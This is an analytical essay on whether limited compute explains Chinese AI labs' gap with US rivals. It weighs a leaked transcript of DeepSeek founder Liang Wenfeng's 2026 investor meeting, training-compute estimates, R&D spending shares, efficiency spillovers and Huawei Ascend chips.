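The most detailed statement comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a transcript of an online meeting he held with investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, which spread across the Chinese internet two months after the meeting. The investors were taking part in the company's first outside fundraising round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, according to Zhang's article for the financial news service Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

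The business news site Huxiu published a copy, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning. According to the file, the meeting took place on May 20. Software transcribed the speech and AI then edited the transcript, without separating the speakers, so names, figures and phrasing may be wrong. Huxiu had no recording to check the text against.

The content as a whole is better supported. An institution that invested in DeepSeek told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the meeting took place in May and that the text was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). DeepSeek did not reply to the newspaper. Fragments of the conversation had also been circulating among investors and AI researchers for a month, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (凤凰网财经, 2026), an article on the finance pages of the Phoenix news site.

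Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) says that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. A fabrication could have frustrated him just as much, but one would then expect a quick denial.

The meeting and the gist of the transcript are therefore probably real, but individual words are unreliable. In the fullest version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and "Office". The Lowdown, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works that translated part of the discussion, interprets "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software. More likely, both words are transcription software errors for the names of two Anthropic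 models, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus. Liang calls matching "Office" a fairly certain goal and matching "MILES" uncertain, which fits two rival models of different strength.

### What Liang says about compute

Liang's central claim is that resources are the only real difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals. In Zhang's translation, Liang says all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". The Chinese is a little softer, because he begins with words that mean "we might say".

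He explains how this would work for talent. China trains plenty of able people, and he thinks those who go abroad are no cleverer than those who stay. But researchers learn by running experiments, and a lab with less compute can offer them fewer, so they gain less experience. This is plausible, and if it is right, comparisons that treat "talent" and "compute" as rival explanations attribute some of the effect of compute to talent. Liang gives no such explanation for applications. Elsewhere in the meeting he says that Chinese companies may be able to match or beat American ones on user experience, so he may not think there is much of a difference to explain.

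Liang says that DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it had the compute to train, not because it thought that size was enough, and that compute stops it from going further. He adds that DeepSeek hasn't yet had the chance to hit a scaling wall, the point at which bigger models and more data stop helping. He says that people in Silicon Valley who think scaling has ended are describing the situation there.

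Tang said in January that the gains from scaling were becoming too small for their cost, while Liang says they are still very noticeable. Both could be right if they mean different scales, since Tang was talking about runs that cost billions. If DeepSeek has never trained a very large model, Liang can't know from experience how much one would gain. But he can report that returns hadn't flattened at the sizes DeepSeek had tried, and that is what matters for the next increase in compute.

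Liang says one reason DeepSeek cuts costs is that more efficient methods let a lab with limited compute train a larger model. This also fits the argument that efficiency doesn't remove the need for chips, because DeepSeek uses the savings to train larger models. Another reason he gives is that his staff want ordinary people to be able to afford the models. If he is being candid, the shortage doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's low costs.

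### Chips, money and too many labs

Liang says compute is short because the chips can't be bought in China and because Chinese labs invest less capital than American ones. His plans for the new money suggest that chip supply limited DeepSeek more than capital did in 2026. He wanted to spend all of it on chips as soon as he could, even at a premium. He told the investors that he would ideally spend the whole sum within half a year, but didn't expect to, because there weren't enough chips at a reasonable price. He would consider it an outstanding performance by the purchasing department if DeepSeek spent 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) by the end of the year.

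In the notation used earlier, Liang is saying that Q (what suppliers can and may deliver) was smaller than B/p (what the budget buys). Price also matters, since he ruled out paying whatever sellers asked. Money would become a limit again if DeepSeek tried to match the largest American models, because Liang says even all 50 billion yuan wouldn't be enough to train one.

Li (2025), in the technology news site TMTPost, quotes Liang as saying in 2023 that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Profits from its parent hedge fund covered its needs at the time. By May 2026 he still put chips first among DeepSeek's constraints but had added capital, probably because frontier models had become so much more expensive.

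Liang's and Zhang's remarks don't establish that US export controls alone caused the shortage. In the passage about causes, Liang says only that the chips can't be bought, not who prevents it. Zhang attributes the restrictions to the US, which is surely right for Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing was also holding back the H200. Liang also said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* translates it. If chips are available to those who break the rules, then the rules restrict the supply and a lack of factory capacity can't be the only cause, though Liang didn't specify whose rules he meant.

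Liang's third explanation is that China has too many companies building large models, a problem unrelated to either government's chip policy. The United States has perhaps three, he says, so its resources are concentrated, whereas in China every company does the same work with a small share. Liang put DeepSeek's own stock, for example, at about 20,000 H-series equivalents, most of which had only just arrived. If he meant H100s, that is less than 1% of the estimated 2.8 million available to Chinese firms. Much of the rest is used for other work or is unsuitable for training, so merging labs wouldn't free all of it. But some of the shortage at each lab comes from dividing the national stock among so many companies. Liang expects the number of serious competitors to fall to three or four.

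### Where the transcript points the other way

Several of Liang's other answers suggest that compute isn't the only constraint. The clearest example is data annotation, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from. Labs need it for post-training, which turns a model that merely predicts text into a useful assistant. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, Liang said the gap was mainly in high-quality annotation and the bottleneck was time. According to The Lowdown's translation, he said the pace "has a ceiling that isn't set by money or cards" (chips). He said American labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on annotation seriously for only about half a year. He expected Chinese labs to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

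Earlier in the same meeting, Liang had instead blamed the cost of annotation. He said high-end annotation costs as much in China as in America, and DeepSeek couldn't pay for it on an American scale, so it started with the cheaper kinds. About half of its core researchers were labelling data. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his later statement that the existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible. He didn't blame chips in either answer. DeepSeek couldn't have closed this gap in May 2026 by adding accelerators, although American labs may have reached this stage sooner because they had more compute, and Liang does mention that they had more cards.

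A lack of compute isn't holding back work on DeepSeek's most important research problem either. Liang wants models that can learn continually, the way a new employee gets to know a company over two months. Without that, he says, no model deserves to be called the next generation. Nobody has found a method that works well, and looking for one takes ideas and very few chips. He compares the search to a lucky dip that anybody can try. The resources go into developing and releasing a model. If Liang is right, the next big advance might come from a lab with few chips, though the lab would presumably need many more to build a large model around it.

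Liang told the investors that sales to businesses would grow fast, but that with current technology, demand rather than compute would eventually limit them. He said he would gladly buy more equipment to serve customers, since it pays for itself in about ten months, but there wasn't enough work for it. The AGI-Next speakers had also described weak business demand. Lin said that American companies were using AI for coding on a scale not yet seen in China, and Yao complained that Chinese businesses were unwilling to pay.

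Weak demand is consistent with DeepSeek being short of compute, because a lab can have enough chips for its paying customers and still want many more for training. But it does suggest that DeepSeek would have gained little in the long run from extra chips for inference, so Liang must value more chips mostly for research and better models. Weak demand also makes the money problem worse, with or without export controls, because a lab with little revenue has less to spend on chips.

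Liang's remarks about DeepSeek's "core interest" are the hardest to reconcile with the compute explanation. He says that keeping the team together is the only thing that matters, and that DeepSeek is certainly not short of money or resources. Other problems, he says, could delay the company by a year at most, while losing its people could make it fail. Later in the same talk, he calls resources the biggest bottleneck. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because he is first discussing whether DeepSeek will reach AGI at all, and later its gap with American labs.

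A one-year delay still counts as a constraint under the definition used here. But the founder thought a chip shortage would delay the final goal, not prevent it, so he was less worried than headlines about the transcript suggested. He even thought China might be able to offer a substitute for foreign models by the end of 2026.

### Was Liang pleading poverty?

Liang was speaking to investors in DeepSeek, and a compute shortage is a good story to tell them. It gives their money an obvious use, excuses the company's lag behind American labs, and makes its past results more impressive. He told the meeting that DeepSeek had got within a year or two of the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power.

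But Liang also told investors things that a founder who only wanted to please them wouldn't say. He said that he would struggle to spend their money, that spending all of it wouldn't buy a model as large as the biggest American ones, and that demand limits sales. He had also put 20 billion yuan of his own into the round, which is a lot of money to spend supporting an excuse, although it presumably also helped him keep control of the company.

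Lobbying is an even less likely motive. The host of the meeting asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details such as the number of chips, and a founder who hoped to influence officials through the press would be unlikely to mention noncompliant chips. Liang also said that most of the machines on order were from Nvidia, which was politically unwise when Beijing was promoting domestic chips and a state investment fund was among the backers.

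The person who leaked the transcript may have had motives too. ChinaTalk asks who in the audience might have wanted to discredit Liang's plans. A hostile leaker could have cut or altered passages, and the versions in circulation differ slightly. For example, the full record blanks out the name of a competitor whose open-source policy Liang calls half-hearted, while 虎嗅网's copy names Zhipu. But the main passages on compute are nearly identical in the full record and in the excerpts from 李 and 温. If both come from the same leaked file, their agreement shows only that the two publishers didn't change those passages.

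Liang's candour makes the transcript better evidence than the conference panels, despite the doubts about its wording. It is strongest on what he knew first-hand, such as how DeepSeek chose the size of its models and why it couldn't spend its money faster. His claim that compute explains every difference with America is a general opinion, and his own answer about annotation contradicts it.

### Tencent and Alibaba after the November rule

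Kok and colleagues report remarks by the heads of two richer companies in November, when the United States announced its restrictions on remote access. On a November 18 earnings call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that with reduced access to advanced computing, a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

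Lau's remarks are fairly direct evidence that US controls matter at the margin, at least in the opinion of an executive whose company rents large numbers of chips abroad. Lin and Liang described a shortage with several causes, but Lau was responding to a rule that Washington had announced two days earlier, and he expected it to slow Tencent's work. Tencent has plenty of money, so a lack of capital is unlikely to explain the slowdown he expected.

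Executives have different incentives on an earnings call than at a conference. They have reason not to invent a problem, because shareholders don't like to hear that a product may be late and misleading them risks legal trouble. But the call is also a good place to prepare an excuse. If Hunyuan was going to be late anyway, Lau could now blame Washington, and by saying that the rule hurt everyone in China he made it clear that Tencent wasn't falling behind its domestic rivals. Wu's remark has a similar weakness. A smaller target makes sense if Alibaba can't get the chips to fill its data centres, but a company with doubts about an expensive plan could also use the rule as a respectable reason to cut it.

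Both men were also making forecasts, because Lau spoke the day before the rule took effect and Wu spoke on the day itself. Neither could yet point to a model the rule had delayed or a data centre it had stopped.

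## How does a smaller stock of chips limit training and research?

Lau's forecast that Tencent's next model would take longer to develop with less compute follows from simple arithmetic. A rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The run's duration is then

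duration ≈ training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The formula covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later reasoning version. The extra reasoning training probably explains most of the difference.

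### Could DeepSeek train the world's largest model?

According to the leaked transcript quoted by 李 and 温, Liang told investors in May 2026 that the largest model in the world has about 800 billion active parameters, and that training one of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That estimate depends on several assumptions. He put DeepSeek's own stock at about 20,000 H-series equivalents, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotes from the same transcript.

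| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 800 billion | Liang's figure, which no US lab has confirmed |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | Assumption, close to the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro in 2026 |
| DeepSeek's chips | 20,000 | Liang's figure, assuming that he meant H100s or H800s |
| Speed of an H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Specified maximum for 16-bit numbers |
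| Speed of a GB300 chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Assumption, about 2.5 times an H100 |
| Utilization | 40% | Assumption, the same for both chips |

The run needs 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would take about 210 days on DeepSeek's 20,000 chips and about 33 days on 50,000 GB300s.

The assumed utilization is generous to DeepSeek. Its V3 run achieved about 34%, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours. At that rate, the 210 days would become about 245. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on H800s, which would mean eight to 18 months.

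The model's size is more uncertain. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 10 trillion total parameters. If it used the same proportion per token as Kimi K3, about 370 billion would be active, and DeepSeek could train such a model in about 100 days. On the other hand, 30 trillion tokens may be too few. Liang didn't say how long he expected the 50,000 GB300s to take. If he meant a three-month run, they could process about 80 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's chips would need 19 months to do the same.

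On the base assumptions, DeepSeek could train a model of this size by giving the run every chip for seven months, so Liang's claim that it can't isn't literally true. But DeepSeek would have no chips left for research or for its users, and the design would be at least seven months old when the run finished. A crash or a bad design choice late in the run would also waste a large part of the year's compute.

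A lack of money doesn't seem to be what prevents the run. The run would take about 100 million chip-hours, which would cost $200 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek used to estimate V3's training cost. Even buying 50,000 GB300s would cost about $2 billion at $40,000 each, and DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. Liang said the whole sum wouldn't be enough, which is hard to reconcile with these prices. He may have been counting the rest of the data centre, the chips for research and the premium that DeepSeek has to pay, or he may have been exaggerating.

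### What have the labs actually trained?

Labs often don't report their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that its researchers estimate many of the figures in its database and label each estimate with their confidence in it. The last two rows of the table below come from the formula, not from Epoch AI, and leave out any compute used after pre-training.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence or basis |
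|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
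| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Formula, with DeepSeek's own figures |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Formula, assuming 30 trillion tokens |

The compute estimate for V4-Pro uses 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, both from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, but Moonshot's announcement of the model doesn't give the number of training tokens. Training K3 would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with as few tokens as K2, or about 3 × 10²⁵ with 50 trillion.

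The gap in training compute between US and Chinese models depends heavily on which models are compared. xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, while GPT-5 used about 16 times as much. Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot, and the compute used for its Qwen3-Max was within about a factor of four of GPT-5's, though the estimates for both models are speculative. The comparison depends on a few models because Epoch AI has no estimate for many leading US models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. xAI also seems to have used unusually large amounts of compute.

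Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Kimi K3's pre-training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

Some of these figures support the efficiency view. V4-Pro took less than half the compute of GPT-4, a far weaker model released three years earlier. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 3 scored 138.7, with an overlapping uncertainty range, but took about 100 times the compute.

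But GPT-5 scored about 150 with less than a fifth of Grok 3's compute, so Grok 3 may have used its compute inefficiently. Its score is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could do with 100 times as much compute. K2 Thinking scored 145. GPT-5's lead over it could come from better methods, more compute or both, and comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell which.

Chinese models were also getting bigger in 2026. Liang said in May that the largest Chinese models had only tens of billions of active parameters, and two months later K3 had 104 billion. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open models have mostly stayed at around a trillion total parameters and improved through better post-training instead. Moonshot predicts that they will fall further behind the best closed models if they continue this way. Moonshot is not a neutral judge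 of big models, having just built one, but it evidently thought more pre-training compute was still worth paying for.

A lab with DeepSeek's stock of chips could complete a single run of this size. At 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s could pre-train V4-Pro in two weeks and K3 in four, assuming 30 trillion tokens for K3. But developing a model involves more than one pre-training run.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and failed attempts

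Most of labs' research and development compute goes into work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu could estimate this share for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, because both had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each released model's training compute, the likely utilization and the rental price of chips, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

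| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI's budget for this other work was about $4.5 billion, roughly 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's. Zhipu's true spending was somewhat higher, because its figure leaves out hardware it owns. The differences reflect funding at least as much as access to chips, because both Chinese companies were small and MiniMax rented all its research compute.

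Labs pay for chips by the hour, so a share of spending is roughly a share of chip time. If final runs take 10% to 23% of chip time, developing V4-Pro would occupy 20,000 chips for about two to five months, compared with two weeks for the final run alone. DeepSeek probably did much of that work before most of its present chips arrived, in which case the work took at least twice as long or involved fewer experiments. Developing the 800-billion-parameter model in the same way would take two and a half to six years.

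A lab can run fewer experiments if it copies others, either by learning from papers and rumours which methods work or by training on the outputs of a better model. Denain and Wu reason that labs behind the frontier should therefore use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Zhipu doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, so the evidence is too limited to settle the question. If copying does save a lot of compute, a shortage limits a follower less than it would limit a leader, but it also gives the follower a reason to remain one.

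All of these labs have enough chips for small experiments. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens would take 1,000 H100s less than nine hours at 40% utilization. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports the efficiency view and fits Liang's remark that looking for new ideas takes few chips.

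However, Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year. A list of ideas that ended up in two successful models also probably leaves out much of the compute used on ideas that failed.

Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute. For V4, DeepSeek wanted to use hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information between a model's layers. They were promising, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so it had to develop a more constrained version. A small test can easily miss a problem like this. For the model in the worked example, a trial with a tenth of the final compute would take all of DeepSeek's chips for three weeks.

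If each idea has a 20% chance of working in a large model, a lab with enough chips to run two large trials has a 36% chance of finding at least one that works, and a lab with enough for ten has an 89% chance. The 20% is invented, and good researchers can raise it by choosing better ideas. But a lab that can run only a few trials has reason to choose safe ideas, which could partly explain the caution that Yao described.

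Reinforcement learning adds to the chip time needed to train a model. In this stage, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attempts. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilization of at most 20%, so an operation in this stage usually takes more chip time than one in pre-training. Comparing runs by FLOP therefore understates the chip time that reinforcement learning needs.

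The stage has also become more complex. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then combined them into one model. For K3, Moonshot trained nine such specialists, covering three areas at three levels of reasoning effort, according to genaiassembling. It created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise) during training and evaluation. These numbers are evidence that Moonshot had enough compute for a great deal of reinforcement learning in 2026, but they don't measure how much more it would have done with more chips.

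### Can efficiency close the gap?

Bank of America analysts took K3, with the 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency that Moonshot reported, as evidence that Chinese labs can still make very large improvements despite limited compute, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Whether such gains bring Chinese labs closer to American ones depends on who gets to use them. With A for algorithmic efficiency and C for physical compute, as before, the American advantage in effective compute is

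(A_US × C_US) / (A_China × C_China)

Suppose that US labs have eight times the chips, roughly the national ratio estimated earlier, and that both sides start with equal efficiency. If Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain stays private and US labs make no progress of their own, the US-to-Chinese ratio of effective compute falls from 8 to 3.2. If US labs copy the gain, efficiency rises by the same factor on both sides and the ratio stays at 8.

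The private case is also less favourable than it looks, because Moonshot compared K3 with its own model from a year earlier, not with what OpenAI or Anthropic had in July 2026. If those companies also became 2.5 times as efficient over the year, the ratio would stay the same even if nobody copied anything.

There is good evidence that published methods spread. Chan notes that Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves computation by applying attention to only part of the preceding text. According to genaiassembling, K3 uses DeepSeek's method of compressing the memory that attention needs, and a refined version of its method of dividing work among the model's experts.

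The best-documented case of a lab outside China copying a Chinese method involves Kimi Delta Attention, one of the main sources of K3's efficiency. Ordinary attention stores information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's method keeps a fixed-size summary and corrects it as new tokens arrive. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the lab's technical report, describes tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's method improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over a similar method that Alibaba had used, and the lab adopted it.

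No comparable evidence exists for the leading US labs, because they publish little about how they build their models. But they can read Moonshot's and DeepSeek's papers, and they have more chips with which to test the methods. At least one US company, Thinking Machines, also used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

Secrecy may widen the ratio, because if Chinese labs publish their gains and American labs hide theirs, only the American labs can use both. Some American methods will still reach China through rumours, departing employees and distillation. According to MR Online, Liang estimated in an interview before the release of V3 that the best Chinese models needed about four times the resources of the world's best for the same result, with weaker training methods and less efficient use of data contributing equally.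 If he was right, American labs at the time had an advantage in efficiency as well as in chips.

By May 2026, Liang thought the efficiency advantage had reversed, at least for the cost of running models. He told investors that US companies don't develop the skill because they don't have to, according to The Lowdown's translation.

Liang also doubts that publishing a method is enough for others to use it well. He said that serving DeepSeek's open models should cost Alibaba or Tencent several times more than it costs DeepSeek, because they lack its optimizations (凤凰网科技). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was talking about inference, not training, but engineering skill plausibly spreads more slowly than papers do. Some of K3's gain also comes from better data and training recipes, though Moonshot didn't say how much in its announcement. A lab can keep the details of its data and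 recipes secret more easily than the design of a model whose parameters anyone can download.

The published evidence therefore best fits the view that labs copy each other's model designs, while part of the gain from data and engineering probably stays private for a time. A lasting private advantage large enough to offset an eightfold difference in chips would be surprising, since the labs concerned publish so much of their work. Moonshot would need to be eight times as efficient as its US rivals, but it claims to be 2.5 times as efficient as its own previous generation.

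Shared efficiency gains could still narrow the performance gap even if the ratio of effective compute never changed. Suppose test scores follow 100 × E / (E + 10), where E is effective compute. A lab with E = 10 scores 50, and a rival with E = 80 scores 89. If a shared improvement multiplies both labs' effective compute by ten, they score 91 and 99. The rival still has eight times the effective compute, but its lead shrinks from 39 points to 8 because scores can't exceed 100. Shared gains should therefore help Chinese labs catch up most on tasks that the best models have nearly mastered, and least on the hardest ones.

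## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese-made chips?

Counting compute in H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in arithmetic speed but otherwise treats Huawei and Nvidia chips as interchangeable. This is tolerable for inference, which splits into many small jobs, but not for training, where thousands of chips have to work on the same job for weeks. If Chinese chips can't do that, the 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic accelerators in ChinaTalk's count help with training only indirectly, by serving users and freeing labs' Nvidia chips for training.

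### What a large training run needs

A model takes up far more memory during training than when it is finished. For each parameter, the usual training method stores a working value, a more precise copy of that value, the latest adjustment and two running averages, about 16 bytes in total. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so training it this way would take about 26 terabytes before processing any text. That would fill the memory of 200 Huawei Ascend 910C chips or 320 Nvidia H100s.

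The lab therefore has to split the model across many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. The chips spend so much time waiting for these results and for data from their own memory that link speed and memory bandwidth matter as much as the advertised arithmetic speed.

The chips also have to keep running. If each one fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every 4.4 hours. Each failure stops the run until it restarts from the last saved copy. If the cluster loses an hour to each restart, that adds up to about 19% of its time. If the chips were half as reliable, it would lose about 31%. A lab that uses slower chips needs more of them for the same run, so it has more failures even if each chip is as reliable as a faster one.

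The last requirement is software. Every operation in a model needs a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has well-tested kernels for almost every operation. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips in general as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

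*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows these problems in practice. The institute's engineers gave V4-Pro further training on Ascend 910Cs and measured where the time went. Communication between chips took 52% of the chips' working time. One kernel, which helps V4 decide which earlier text matters, took 17% of the remaining time, but the units that do its arithmetic were active for less than a tenth of the time it ran. An operation that only converts numbers between formats ran 40,063 times in a single training step.

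With the standard open-source setup, utilization on the Ascend chips was 11.67%. The engineers raised it to 34.22% by splitting the model differently, merging small kernels and rewriting the worst ones. DeepSeek got about 34% when it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s. The comparison is rough because V4-Pro is more complicated than V3, but it suggests that low utilization on Ascends is largely a software problem that skilled engineers can fix.

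### How the chips compare

The figures for Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI, TrendForce and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), and those for Nvidia's chips come from Nvidia's published specifications. Link speeds are for one direction, and the GB300 row is for one GPU in that system.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
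| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

The newer Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C by this measure. Epoch AI says this is because Huawei made the chip smaller. The 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did, and large chips are more likely to contain a defect. However, the 950 handles 8-bit numbers well. A lab that can train at this lower precision gets about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second from a 950, compared with 0.8 × 10¹⁵ from a 910C working in 16 bits. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as a 950.

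The two versions of the 950 differ only in memory, but that difference matters for training. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, a part of inference that needs little memory bandwidth. Forrester lists the 950DT as the version for training, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be 950DTs.

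Huawei does best at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs at full speed, while Nvidia's fastest network connects 72 GPUs, and traffic leaving that group slows to about a ninth of the speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 chips, though distant chips will have to share parts of the network. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few of its specialized parts, and the resulting traffic is often a bottleneck. In the Shenzhen measurements, this traffic accounted for only 14.5% of communication time on CloudMatrix, which supports Huawei's claim to be good at connecting chips.

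Memory caused more trouble. Each of the 910C's two processors has 64 GB, and the training setup already used up to 55 GB. The engineers had to reject one schedule for dividing the work among the chips because it would have needed more memory than the processors had.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

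The Financial Times published this account on August 14, 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* and insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May, and the newspaper called the failed training the main reason for the delay, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

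All of the inside information, including the officials' encouragement, the failed runs and the reason for the delay, comes from three people whom the Financial Times did not name. Other outlets, including Semafor in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), repeated the newspaper's story, so their articles add little evidence. Ritwik Gupta, an expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times on the record that people consider Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). His comment makes the story more plausible, but he was talking about Huawei's software in general.

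It is also unclear what went wrong. SiliconANGLE mentions instability and slow links between chips as common complaints about Ascends. Either could ruin a long training run while doing much less harm to inference, where a failed chip interrupts only a few users. This fits the report that Huawei's engineers had more success getting inference to work.

A different explanation for the delay had appeared seven weeks earlier. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that attributed the delay to a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips after the US restricted their sale in April. The Information's sources, who were also anonymous, said Liang was still dissatisfied with R2's performance after months of work.

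The two accounts are compatible. DeepSeek may have lost months on Ascends and then returned to Nvidia just as the H20 became scarce. The shortage would have mattered mostly for serving R2, since many users were running R1 on H20s. But Liang could also have been dissatisfied for a reason unrelated to chips, such as a training method that didn't work. A week after the Financial Times story, DeepSeek released V3.1, an update to its older V3 model, instead of R2. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, describes V3.1 as optimized for Chinese chips, so DeepSeek evidently hadn't given up on them after the failure.

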